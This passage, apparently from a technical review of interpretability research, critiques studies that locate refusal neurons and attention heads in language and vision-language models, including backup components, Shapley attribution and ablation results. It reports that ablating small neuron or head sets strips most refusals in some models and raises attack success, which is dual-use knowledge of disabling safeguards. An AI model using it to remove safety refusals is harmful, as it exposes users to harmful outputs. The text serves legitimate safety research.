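Counterweights may explain this. Suppose a head contributes −0.8 to the margin in the intact model and −0.3 after the removal. Freezing it at −0.8 lowers the margin by 0.5, although the head never supported the correct name. In another comparison, a list that repeatedly included a negative name mover caused a loss of 1.62. A refusal study that uses freezing should therefore report whether each neuron supports or opposes refusal before and after the primaries are removed.

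Gong and colleagues also ablated each list together with the name movers and compared the result with ablating the name movers and the documented backups. For the growth list, the margin differed from this reference by 0.99 on average. They call this a close match, but the intact margin is only 2.57, and random heads gave a difference of 1.24. The next-token probabilities matched more convincingly, with a divergence of 0.17 for the growth list and 0.47 for random heads.

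### Results beyond the name movers

To test other mechanisms, Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of primary head in turn, each with three forms of prompt. After each removal, they froze the remaining heads one at a time and used the loss of performance to measure how much each head contributed to the repair. They compared these measurements with the growth ranking on separate prompts. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.123, with a 95% interval from 0.047 to 0.201. The correlation was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads, and 0.03 for heads that detect repeated words.

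The two measures may disagree partly because, when a counterweight weakens, the freezing test counts the change as repair while the growth score falls. Even so, a correlation this low means that growth is a poor guide to how much repair most heads contribute.

A further test covered eight models from six families, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers removed the four strongest induction heads along with ten more heads chosen by how much their effect grew. In every model, performance on repeated text fell further than when the ten extra heads were random, by a factor of 6.7 on average across families. Much of that average comes from Qwen2.5-7B, which had a factor of 22.5. Without it, the average is 3.6 for heads chosen by growth and 4.4 for heads chosen by ordinary single ablation. Removing any head that matters for the task can lower performance, whether or not the head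 is a backup, so this test provides little evidence that measuring growth finds backups in larger models.

### Comparison with a repeated search

Both methods remove known components and look again, but they start from different information and produce different results.

| | Repeated search | Conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | queries the model refuses and queries it answers | a primary set identified in advance |
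| Measurements per candidate | one in each round | one in each of two states |
| Cost for 500 candidates and 250 queries | 200,000 runs per round, including 300 controls | about 250,000 runs, without controls |
| Result | neurons that pass a significance test | a ranking with no cut-off |
| What it can mistake for a backup | a neuron that already mattered | a component whose effect grows without supporting the behaviour |
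| What it can miss | primaries with perfect backups, and neurons that fail the screen | backups of primaries outside the set, and opponents that become supporters |

Conditional co-ablation can work with fewer prompts than the table assumes, since 16 were enough for an AUROC of 0.931 in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on 48 prompts in six minutes on one GPU. At that speed, scoring a million neurons would take about four days. Researchers could then skip the screen, although harmful requests in a chat format may be longer and slower to run.

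Neither method handles backups that can replace each other. If either of two backups can replace the primaries, ablating just one after removing the primaries has no effect, so neither backup's effect grows and neither passes a second round. The known backups partly overlap in this way. With the name movers gone, ablating the eight backups separately lowers the margin by a total of about 0.82, but ablating them together lowers it by 1.02.

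A researcher could also combine the two methods by using the strongest neurons from the first round of a repeated search as the primary set, then measuring the effects of the remaining candidates and the controls with the primary set intact and again with it ablated. The growth in the controls' effects would show how much growth to expect by chance, which Gong and colleagues' ranking does not show. Li and colleagues say they did not examine interactions between neurons, and this comparison would be a direct way to start.

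Conditional co-ablation has not yet been tested on refusal, or properly tested on neurons. Gong and colleagues ran it on 96 groups of MLP neurons in GPT-2 small, but only to check that the calculation worked. Its measure covers the whole vocabulary, so it needs no list of refusal phrases, but a neuron that affects only the choice between "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" could score highly. For refusal, the researcher should also measure growth in the logit gap between refusing and complying openers, keeping its sign.

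### Averaging over many removed sets

A researcher who has no primary set could instead average a neuron's effect over many different sets of removed neurons. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, do this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's reward among its members. Let $N$ be all $n$ neurons and $V(T)$ the model's performance when only the neurons in $T$ are active. The value of neuron $i$ is

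$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(T\cup\{i\}) - V(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}$$

An equivalent procedure is to ablate the neurons one at a time, record how much performance falls when neuron $i$ is ablated, and average that drop over all possible orders.

In the earlier toy model of a primary and a dormant backup, the primary's effect on the refusal score is 0.018 if it is ablated first and 0.900 if it is ablated second, so its value is the average, 0.459. The backup's effects are 0 and 0.882, so its value is 0.441. Both neurons clearly matter by this measure, and the researcher didn't have to know either in advance.

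But the values don't show whether there is a backup or which neuron it is. Each neuron has a value of 0.425 in both the earlier OR and AND cases, because the Shapley value divides an interaction equally among its members. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a simplified version for attention heads in which this equal split is explicit, with half of each pairwise interaction added to a head's own term.

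Averaging also dilutes an effect that appears only after a particular set is removed. If a backup acts only when all $k$ primaries are missing, and each primary could sustain the behaviour alone, averaging assigns the backup $1/(k+1)$ of the total effect, which is 1/4 for three primaries and 1/77 for 76. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) describes a similar loss in an example where three input features are informative only in combination. Scores that average over contexts give the interaction a size of ¼, although its full size is ½.

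Ghorbani and Zou tested their method on image classifiers, where the units were filters that each detect a visual pattern. To remove a filter, they replaced its output with its mean. In Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters, removing the ten with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. For four image classes they examined, the filters with the highest Shapley values also mattered more to recognising the class than those chosen by single ablation.

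Calculating Shapley values exactly requires testing every subset of neurons. *SHAPE* (2026), which applies Shapley values to the expert modules of language models, notes that this is NP-hard. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimate the values by removing filters in random orders. They stop each order once performance has collapsed, and concentrate further samples on filters near the boundary of the top 100. In a network with 2,976 filters, this reduced the samples needed for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000. At 10,000 samples each, 500 candidate refusal neurons would take five million runs, even with one query per sample. That is 25 times as many as one round of Li and colleagues' search.

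For refusal, it is also difficult to choose which neurons to include. If the calculation covers the whole model, about half of the sampled sets leave fewer than half of the neurons active, and such a model may not produce an answer coherent enough to classify as a refusal. Restricting the calculation to 500 candidates keeps most of the model working, but a backup outside the list then stays active in every sample and continues to mask the effect of removing the neurons it compensates for.

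## Checking what the located neurons control

Researchers add a neuron to the final list because ablating it lowers the refusal score more than ablating an arbitrary neuron does. To learn what the whole list controls, they ablate all its neurons together, have the model write full responses to new prompts, and compare the results with those from ablating equally many random neurons. They also need to check that the ablated model keeps its other abilities, and that activating the neurons on harmless prompts makes the original model refuse.

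### Ablating the whole set on new prompts

Li and colleagues held each model's full set of text neurons at their safe-input means and had GPT-4o judge the responses. They used three groups of prompts:

- a held-out fifth of the queries they had collected for the search
- 200 prompts from *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a dataset of risky questions that a model should not simply answer as asked
- 472 direct harmful requests, each in eight versions, one with text alone and seven with an added image, such as a blank square or a photograph

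The table gives falls in percentage points for the first two groups and refusal rates for the third.

| Model | Fall, held-out | Fall, *Do-Not-Answer* | Direct requests, intact | Direct requests, ablated | Share of refusal left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0 | 16.5 | 84.8% | 12.8% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 33.0 | 21.0 | 93.0% | 6.0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.5 | 7.5 | 98.3% | 87.2% | 89% |
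| Qwen3-VL-32B | 14.5 | 4.5 | 97.0% | 70.0% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 7.5 | 98.3% | 90.3% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 9.0 | 7.5 | 97.9% | 57.9% | 59% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 21.0 | 15.0 | 88.3% | 45.2% | 51% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 18.5 | 11.5 | 89.3% | 40.4% | 45% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 17.5 | 2.0 | 98.4% | 71.7% | 73% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 29.5 | 8.0 | 72.5% | 7.5% | 10% |

Refusal fell in every model on every group of prompts. On direct requests it fell by 43 percentage points on average, leaving refusal rates between 6% and 90%. Refusal had the most room to fall on these requests, because Li and colleagues kept only those that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. They give no baseline rates for the other two groups, so a 20-point fall there could be a fifth of all refusals or half of them.

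The held-out queries appear to be the same fifth on which Li and colleagues calculated each neuron's difference in activation. If so, they were used to choose the candidates and are not fully independent of the search. The direct requests may overlap with the search too, since HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, supplied a third of the search queries and 102 of the 472 requests. *Do-Not-Answer* is the most independent of the three tests. Every model's refusals fell less on it than on the held-out queries, either because some of the neurons respond to the kind of prompt used in the search or because the models refused fewer of the new prompts to begin with.

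Small falls in refusal rate are hard to interpret. Gemma's 2-point fall on *Do-Not-Answer* is a net change of four responses out of 200. If four changed from refusal to compliance and none changed back, a one-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.06. Judges can also disagree by more than that: in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), two automatic judges rated the same three altered models, and the refusal rates they gave differed by 2.3, 3.7 and 7.4 points. Li and colleagues use one judge throughout, so a constant bias cancels out when they compare a model before and after ablation. But ablation changes the style of the responses, which may change the judge's bias.

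### Comparing with random sets

Li and colleagues ablated their 300 control neurons one at a time. They do not report ablating random sets of 48 to 130 neurons together, so we don't know how much that would reduce refusal. In the earlier invented example, ablating a control neuron lowered the refusal score by 0.0005 on average. Ablating a hundred would lower it by 0.05, or 5 points, if their effects added up. That is not far below the falls of 8 or 9 points in Qwen3.5-9B, but it could hardly explain the fall of 87 points in Qwen3-VL-2B.

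Results from other models suggest that ablating random sets of neurons usually has little effect. When Liu and colleagues ablated 50 random neurons in Qwen3-4B, from the same layers as the 50 they had located, the gap between refusing and complying logits changed by 0.2%. Lu and colleagues also found negligible effects from random sets as large as the ones that made their models collapse. A refusal study should still test its own random sets, matched to the located set by layer, component and the size of the change in activation. If the located set lowers refusal more than each of 19 random sets, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

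Comparison with random sets doesn't test whether the located neurons are specific to refusal. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) studied neurons involved in a model writing in its reasoning that it may be being tested. Intervening on these neurons also lowered refusal on two benchmarks of harmful requests. The paper describes three possible routes. The first is through the written reasoning, which no longer mentions a test and which the final answer depends on. The intervention may also reduce awareness of the test that the model doesn't write down, or the neurons may contribute to the refusal direction themselves. In a reasoning model, a set of neurons could therefore pass every comparison with random sets and yet affect refusal only by changing what the model writes before its answer. Holding the written reasoning fixed during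 the ablation would test for the first route.

### What the remaining refusal shows about the search

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures completeness by what is left after ablating a circuit $C$:

$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,m(M) - m(\varnothing)\,]}$$

Here $m$ is the measure of behaviour, $M$ the intact model, $\overline{C}$ the model with the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. A complete circuit scores 0. A model with everything ablated could not write a refusal, so if $m$ is the refusal rate, $m(\varnothing)$ is about zero. The score is then the share of refusal that remains after the circuit is ablated, which the table lists in its last column. It ranges from 0.06 for Qwen3-VL-2B to 0.92 for Qwen3.5-9B.

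Li and colleagues call their neurons the dominant refusal pathway. That description fits Qwen3-VL-2B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, but ablating these neurons in Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-VL-8B left about nine tenths of refusals in place. The number of neurons does not indicate how much they control, since ablating 48 removed most refusals in Qwen3-VL-2B and ablating 100 removed few in Qwen3.5-9B.

A high score means that something outside the set can sustain refusal. Wang and colleagues give the example of two whole circuits in an OR pair, where ablating the known one leaves the other working. In Li's models, the missing parts could include neurons that passed the screen but ranked too low to be tested, as well as the MLPs' output channels, which the image search covered but the text search did not. Some of the remaining refusal may not depend on a small number of neurons.

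A score near 0 is weaker evidence than it looks, because ablating one indispensable step ends refusal however many other neurons take part. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a stricter criterion. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ from the circuit should leave the same performance as removing $K$ from the whole model:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0$$

There are too many subsets to test, so they sample some at random and remove whole classes of component at once. For refusal neurons, a class could be all the neurons in one layer or all those found in one round. But the first term requires a model in which only the circuit works, and such a model may be unable to write a response that can be classified.

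*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) separates completeness from minimality, which requires a circuit to be as small as possible while still reproducing the behaviour. Ablating all the located neurons together does not test minimality, because refusal would fall just as far if some of them contributed nothing. Releasing the neurons from ablation in small groups would identify the ones that don't contribute. The paper also reports that, on the indirect-object task, each combination of search method and output measure found only some of the known heads, and different combinations found different subsets. Repeating a refusal search with another measure may therefore add neurons that further rounds with the first measure would miss.

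### Losing the decision or losing the wording

After an ablation, a model may stop writing "I cannot" and still give no help. Li and colleagues look for this by scoring the same responses in two ways. The keyword score looks only for the 17 stock phrases. The judge, GPT-4o, also counts warnings without usable harmful content, referrals to safety resources and generic non-answers. They then divide one change by the other:

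$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{fall in judge-rated refusal}}{\text{fall in keyword-matched refusal}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the model has mostly lost the usual refusal wording, while a ratio near 1 suggests it has also lost the decision to refuse. The table shows five of the ten models. The falls are numbers of responses out of 200, and the direct requests are text only.

| Model | Keyword fall, *Do-Not-Answer* | Judge fall, *Do-Not-Answer* | Ratio, *Do-Not-Answer* | Ratio, direct requests |
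|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 45 | 42 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 70 | 15 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 47 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 34 | 16 | 0.47 | 1.88 |

Gemma-4-31B has a ratio of 0.09 on *Do-Not-Answer* and 0.97 on the other set of prompts. After ablation, 47 fewer responses on *Do-Not-Answer* contained a stock phrase, but the judge counted only four fewer refusals. The most likely reason is that these questions allow more kinds of safe response. Under the dataset's criteria, an answer is safe if it declines, disputes the question's assumptions, or gives general advice with a suitable disclaimer. When Gemma no longer writes "I cannot", it can still dispute a false claim about a group of people or give cautious medical advice, and the judge may count either as a refusal. A direct request for harmful instructions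 allows fewer safe alternatives to declining, so a response that loses the stock phrase more often stops being a refusal. Li and colleagues report that the ratio depends on the prompts but did not test this explanation. Sorting Gemma's responses into the dataset's own categories before and after ablation would test it.

The keyword list may also overstate the change in wording. It includes "I do not" and "don't think", which appear in many ordinary answers, so part of a drop in keyword matches can come from responses that were never refusals.

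GLM's ratio of 1.88 means the judge's count fell by nearly twice as much as the keyword count. This can happen if responses still open with an apology but then comply, or if the intact model often refused without a stock phrase. The ratio compares only the totals, so it can't show which responses changed. Suppose 20 responses lose their stock phrase but still refuse, and 20 others keep the phrase but comply. The ratio is 1, although no response lost both the phrase and the refusal. Counting the responses with each combination of keyword and judge results would avoid this problem.

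Li and colleagues conclude that eight of the ten models show an effect on the decision to refuse, with ratios from 0.37 to 1.88 on direct requests. A cut-off of 0.37 is generous, because at that ratio almost two thirds of the fall in stock phrases has no matching fall in refusals. By the same cut-off, only six models qualify on *Do-Not-Answer*.

In Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking, the average over eight versions of each direct request fell by 40 points. The keyword rate cannot fall by more than 100 points, so a ratio of 0.13 limits the judge-rated fall on text alone to about 13 points. The versions with images must therefore account for most of the 40-point fall, even though the search for these neurons used only text.

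A model that stops refusing may still not give a harmful answer. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), ablation lowered refusal rates by 32 to 85 points in eight models, but scores on a rubric for harmful compliance rose by an average of only 6% in the Llama models and 31% in the Qwen models. A study that reports only refusal rates could therefore overstate how much the neurons prevent harmful answers.

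### Fifty neurons and a refusal template

Liu and colleagues examined the wording more closely in Qwen3-4B, using the 50 neurons that ranked highest in their perturbation probing. Ablating all 50 reduced the refusal gap by 64% on the 16 prompts used to find the neurons and by 57% on 200 HarmBench prompts. The ranking within these 50 transferred less well. Ablating only the top ten reduced the gap by 56% in the paper's comparison with gradient methods but by only 1.8% on the HarmBench prompts, where it took 20 neurons to reach a 40% reduction.

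The near-additivity that Liu and colleagues found in pairs of neurons also held for larger groups. Of the 50 neurons, 22 promote refusing openers and 28 suppress complying ones. Ablating both groups together reduced the gap by an amount within 13% of the sum of their separate effects. Adding up the neurons' direct effects predicted a joint effect of −38.5 on the researchers' scale, and the measured effect was −37.9. Self-repair would have made the measured fall noticeably smaller than predicted. But the 50 neurons are in the last seven layers, where little computation remains to compensate, and neurons in the same layer receive the same input and cannot affect one another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the joint effect of two neurons differed from the sum by 6% on average when they were in the same layer and by 26% when they were in different layers. Additivity among late neurons is therefore poor evidence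 that middle-layer refusal neurons have no backups.

In 296 of the 520 responses mentioned earlier (57%), the format change replaced a formulaic refusal with a warning, for example that hacking is illegal and can lead to prosecution. Another 96 responses were unclear, and some of these began an article or a story on the requested topic.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control the format of a refusal and not the decision to refuse, but this depends on how the 96 unclear responses are counted. About 395 responses lost the formulaic refusal. Li's ratio would be about 0.01 if a judge counted only the three compliant responses as lost refusals, and 0.25 if it also counted the unclear ones. The paper also reports a smaller test that seems to contradict the larger one. On the original prompts, ablating the top 50 neurons changed 12 of 14 refusals to "compliance", judged from the first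 60 tokens. That test may have counted any response without a refusal template as compliance, including the warnings.

A result like this is likely because Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by their direct effect on words such as "Sorry" and "Sure", which favours neurons that choose the opening words. The warnings survived the ablation of 500 neurons, and the researchers attribute this to knowledge from the model's original training on text. But neurons that control the warnings could still exist and rank low because they hardly affect the first word. Li's refusal score also depends on the first token, which may be why several of their sets changed the wording much more than the decision.

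Using the same ranking, Liu and colleagues found no effective neurons in Gemma-2-9B or in the Gemma-4 model they tested, and they suggest that these architectures shield refusal from ablation. But Li and colleagues, who rank neurons differently and find most of theirs in the middle layers, lowered refusal of direct requests by 27 points in Gemma-4-31B. When an ablation has no effect, the reason may therefore be the ranking rather than the model.

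### Activating the neurons on harmless prompts

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the 50 neurons are sufficient for refusal in Qwen3-4B. Copying these neurons' activations from a harmful prompt into benign ones reproduced 89.5% of the difference in the refusal gap between the harmful and benign prompts, and the model refused all six benign prompts they tried.

Ordinary models rarely refuse harmless requests, so six refusals out of six are very unlikely to be a coincidence. They show that the signal can cause a refusal, but six prompts are too few to establish how reliably it does. Even if the six were a random sample of harmless prompts, the true success rate could be as low as 61% (at 95% confidence), and showing a rate of at least 95% would take 59 successes in a row. The researchers also report no comparison in which random neurons from the same layers receive their values from a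 harmful prompt, so some of the effect could come from the disturbance rather than from the located neurons in particular.

Activating the neurons also tests what they are sufficient for. If they mainly trigger the refusal template, the model may write "I'm unable to assist" and continue in the same way without ever treating the request as harmful. Reading the reasons the model gives would help show whether this is happening. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) added refusal directions to the residual stream on prompts that models normally accept. Refusals generally increased, most strongly in Llama models. In one matched pair of prompts, a direction specific to refusals for lack of knowledge produced more talk of uncertainty, while one specific to safety refusals produced more talk of safety.

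Li and colleagues report no activation test for their sets. They could run one by setting the neurons to their average values on refused queries while the model processes harmless queries. If the model still answered them, the neurons could still be necessary for refusal, as in the AND case.

### Checking that the model still works

The number of neurons that must be removed before a model collapses varies widely. The four whose loss made LLaVA-1.5-7B collapse were MLP output channels, and Lu and colleagues got the same result by masking five gate channels. InstructBLIP, built on a language model of the same size, collapsed only after they masked at least 1,000. Removing a set of 50 to 130 neurons might therefore make one model collapse without harming another.

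If a model collapses into repeating characters, the keyword score counts it as no longer refusing, because the output contains no stock refusal phrase. Li's judge can only choose between refusal and "substantive harmful content", so it would probably classify the same output as a refusal. Collapse is therefore unlikely to explain the falls in judge-rated refusal, but some of the remaining refusals could be garbled text.

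Li and colleagues check general ability mainly with perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) also uses perplexity as the main measure, on the grounds that it reflects local prediction, syntax and coherence and reacts strongly to local damage. It then checks the findings on other tasks, which is important because an average can hide damage to a few tokens. If one token in 50 became 35 times less likely and the rest stayed the same, perplexity would rise by only about 7%, close to the largest rise that Li and colleagues found (7.4%, in Qwen2.5-VL-7B).

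Before their models collapsed, Lu and colleagues saw damage that did not show up in perplexity. As they masked the first four gate neurons in LLaVA, a score for how well its descriptions matched the images fell from 31 to 21, about the level of randomly paired images and text. Perplexity stayed stable until they masked the fifth neuron, when it rose more than 2,000-fold. The models' outputs already contained unintelligible words before the collapse.

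The other ability tests cover only some of Li's models. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.3 points in seven models, which is good evidence that their knowledge survived. MMLU results are missing for both Qwen3.5-9B models and for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, whose refusal of direct requests fell by 65 points. Accuracy on MMMU, a similar test with images, changed by at most 1.1 points in five models. But the intact models scored only 20–31%, close to chance on four-option questions, so the test could show little loss of ability.

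All these tests use ordinary questions, on which the ablation changes little. Harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as how a poison affects the body, would be a harder test. They may activate the neurons more strongly, and a useful model should still answer them correctly after the ablation.

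## Refusal prompted by text and refusal prompted by images

Harmful content can reach a vision-language model in a question, in an image or in both, and an image always comes with a question. If the model refuses a harmful image paired with a harmful question, either could be the cause. A neuron whose ablation makes such refusals less frequent might respond to harmful words, harmful images or the combination.

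Many older test sets have this problem. *VLSBench* (2024) used a judge to classify image-text pairs from existing safety datasets, then classified the questions without their images. Nearly all the harmful pairs had a question that was harmful by itself, and the exceptions were less than 1% of the pairs. A model could do well on such data without using the image, so Li and colleagues built two new datasets, one to find neurons that respond to harmful images and one to measure what causes refusal.

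### Holding the question fixed

In the dataset for finding neurons, every image comes with the same neutral question. The model is told that the image shows an activity and is asked to "List steps in detail to perform this activity". Because the wording never changes, any difference in refusal between two prompts must come from the images.

Li and colleagues started with 21,211 harmful images. Two language models rated how harmful each image was and how well the question suited it, and the researchers kept the 2,417 that scored at least 4 out of 5 on both. They added 2,417 harmless photographs from general image collections. The two groups differ in more than harm, because they come from different collections and the researchers don't describe requiring the harmless photographs to suit the question. So a neuron could pass the screen by responding to a photographic style, or to whether the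 picture shows an activity.

The evaluation dataset uses the 472 direct harmful requests from the ablation tests of the text neurons. For each request, it pairs each of three questions with each of eight image conditions, which makes about 11,300 prompts per model. The question is the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question or the neutral question about the image. The image conditions are no image, a blank square, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful image, and the text of the harmful request in plain type, in handwriting or on a poster.

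### How far refusal follows the words

The table averages the judge-rated refusal rates of the ten models.

| Question | No image | Ordinary photograph | Harmful image | Harmful request in plain type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93% | 95% | 91% | 89% |
| Unrelated harmless question | 3% | 14% | 18% | 29% |
| Neutral question about the image | n/a | not reported | 65% | 88% |

When the image is harmful, changing the question from harmful to harmless lowers refusal from 91% to 18%. When the question is harmful, replacing an ordinary photograph with a harmful image changes refusal by only 4 points. Most of that 18% is not a response to harm, because the models refuse 14% of the time even when shown an ordinary photograph with an unrelated question. Writing the harmful request inside the image raises refusal to 29%, presumably because the models read the words. The two Qwen3.5-9B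 models are exceptions, as they refuse about 11% of the time whether the image contains the written request or an ordinary scene.

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on text, including text inside images. The design of the tests in the first two rows of the table favours that conclusion. Most of the models already refused these requests as plain text, so adding a harmful image could not increase refusal much. The harmless question has nothing to do with the picture, so a model should answer it no matter how harmful the picture is.

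In the third row, where the answer depends on the image, models refuse harmful images 65% of the time on average. The rate ranges from 10% in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93% in Qwen3.5-9B, and most of these models often refuse even when the text contains no harmful words. Some of the 65% may not be true refusals. The judge has only two labels, so it may count a refusal when a model mistakes a harmful scene for a harmless one and lists harmless steps. The rate for the same question with ordinary photographs would show how often this happens.

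The gap between 65% and 88% is also weaker evidence than it appears that text plays a special role, because the written request states exactly what the user wants, while a photograph only suggests it. A fairer comparison would use a written description of each photograph, with no more detail than the picture gives.

Images can also weaken refusal. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding a harmful image to a harmful request lowered refusal from 91% to 77%, while adding an ordinary photograph left it at 91%. In about half of the responses that changed, the model referred to the image before complying. In Qwen3-VL-2B, by contrast, every kind of image raised refusal of harmful requests.

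Judging text and image together is a separate difficulty. *VLSU*, a benchmark of 8,187 image-text pairs, found that models were over 90% accurate when either the image or the text gave a clear safety signal, but 20–55% accurate when the answer depended on combining them. In 34% of the errors on combined cases, the model had correctly classified the image and the text when judging each separately. A fixed neutral question cannot reveal neurons that detect such combinations, because the text never varies.

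### The same search with images

Li and colleagues repeated their three-round search with images and the neutral question. They used the same tests as for text but added the MLP output channels to the search. In the table, "visual neurons" are those that the image search confirmed. The last three columns show results for harmful images from the evaluation dataset with the neutral question, and the changes are in percentage points.

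| Model | Text neurons | Visual neurons | Change on held-out search images, visual neurons ablated | Refusal of new images, intact | Change, text neurons ablated | Change, visual neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | −40.0 | 62.1% | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | −23.6 | 56.3% | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | −7.4 | 89.2% | −14.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | −10.4 | 88.7% | −25.6 | +5.6 |
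| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | −33.5 | 93.4% | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | −40.0 | 50.8% | −9.2 | +5.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | −2.8 | 57.8% | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | −8.5 | 55.4% | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 0 | n/a | 89.1% | −26.4 | n/a |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | n/a | 10.4% | +0.2 | n/a |

The search found 0 to 9 visual neurons per model, compared with 48 to 130 text neurons. Of the 40 visual neurons in total, 29 are gate or up channels, 6 are MLP output channels and 5 are attention outputs. The wider search does not explain the difference, because the extra component, MLP output channels, supplied only 6 neurons.

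Ablating these few neurons lowers refusal of held-out images from the search dataset by a median of 17 points, about the same as ablating the full text sets does for held-out text. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one neuron accounts for a 40-point drop. Refusal of those images therefore depends heavily on a few neurons in some models, which does not fit Li and colleagues' description of visual safety as diffuse.

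The effects of ablating visual neurons mostly do not carry over to new images. Li and colleagues report changes of less than 4 points on the evaluation dataset in seven of the eight models with visual neurons. For harmful images with the neutral question, the setting closest to the search, ablation raised refusal in six of the eight. The question was the same in both datasets, so the difference must come from the images. Li and colleagues suggest that the neurons respond to surface features of the search images, which would explain why they do not detect visual harm in general.

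Ablating the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful images by 20 points on average, although the search that found them used no images. The ablation removed about 30% of the intact models' refusal of harmful images, compared with 47% of their refusal of direct harmful requests. In Qwen3.5-9B, it lowered refusal more for harmful images (33 points) than for direct requests (8 points). At least some of the neurons that support refusal of text therefore seem to also support refusal of images.

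Li and colleagues report no comparison with random sets of neurons, either here or in the text tests. If they calculated the replacement values from harmless text, those values could also be unusual for a prompt with an image, and the resulting disturbance might account for part of the fall in refusals. Repeating the ablation with averages from harmless images would test this.

### Why the image search may have missed neurons

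The lack of visual neurons in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking is weak evidence that none exist, because the model refused only 5.7% of the harmful images used in the search, which left little refusal for an ablation to remove. No neuron passed in Gemma-4-31B either, even though it used refusal phrases on more than 90% of these images.

One possible reason is that a search that tests one neuron at a time could miss a group with a large combined effect. Ablating all 123 of Gemma's text neurons lowered its refusal of harmful images by 26 points, or about 0.2 points per neuron if they contributed equally. In the earlier example with invented controls, a neuron had to lower the refusal score by 0.0079, or about 0.8 points, to pass by itself. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure widens the gap between the two searches because it is more lenient when many neurons pass.

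Reading activations only at the last token can miss a neuron that responds only to the part of an image showing a weapon, or to a harmful word early in a prompt. *SGM* (Wang, AprilPyone and Echizen, 2025) avoids this by taking each neuron's highest activation over all image patches and text tokens, then measuring how well that value separates toxic from non-toxic examples. The method looks for neurons that promote toxic output rather than refusal neurons, and weakening the ones it found cut harmful responses in LLaVA-1.5-7B from 59% to 10% on one set of image tests. A researcher could use the same measure to find candidate refusal neurons, but would also need to ablate them at the image positions.

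The choice of images better explains why the visual neurons fail to transfer than why there are so few of them. BeaverTails-V supplies 82.5% of the harmful images, so the search could easily select neurons that respond to something peculiar to that collection. But a neuron that detects visual harm in general should respond to those images too, so the search should still have been able to find it.

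Finally, refusal of images may depend on whole attention heads. Li and colleagues tested attention outputs one channel at a time, but each head writes to many channels, so replacing one channel removes only a small part of the head's contribution. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that ablating a small number of heads made attacks more successful without reducing the models' usefulness.

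Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, ablated five heads in each model they tested. Among requests that the intact models refused, the share of successful attacks rose by 59 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67 in MiniGPT-v2-7B. The most important heads were in early layers, whereas MiniGPT-v2's activations separated harmful from harmless inputs most clearly around layer 15. The researchers infer that these models may judge safety before they have fully understood the input.

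The heads may appear in early layers partly because the researchers ranked each head by how far ablating it turned the main direction of the final layer's activations. Ablating an early head can turn that direction by disturbing every later layer. The researchers dropped candidate heads that also ranked highly on harmless image questions, which helps to rule out general damage. Because they started only from refused requests, the attack rate could only rise, so ablating random heads from the same layers would be an important comparison.

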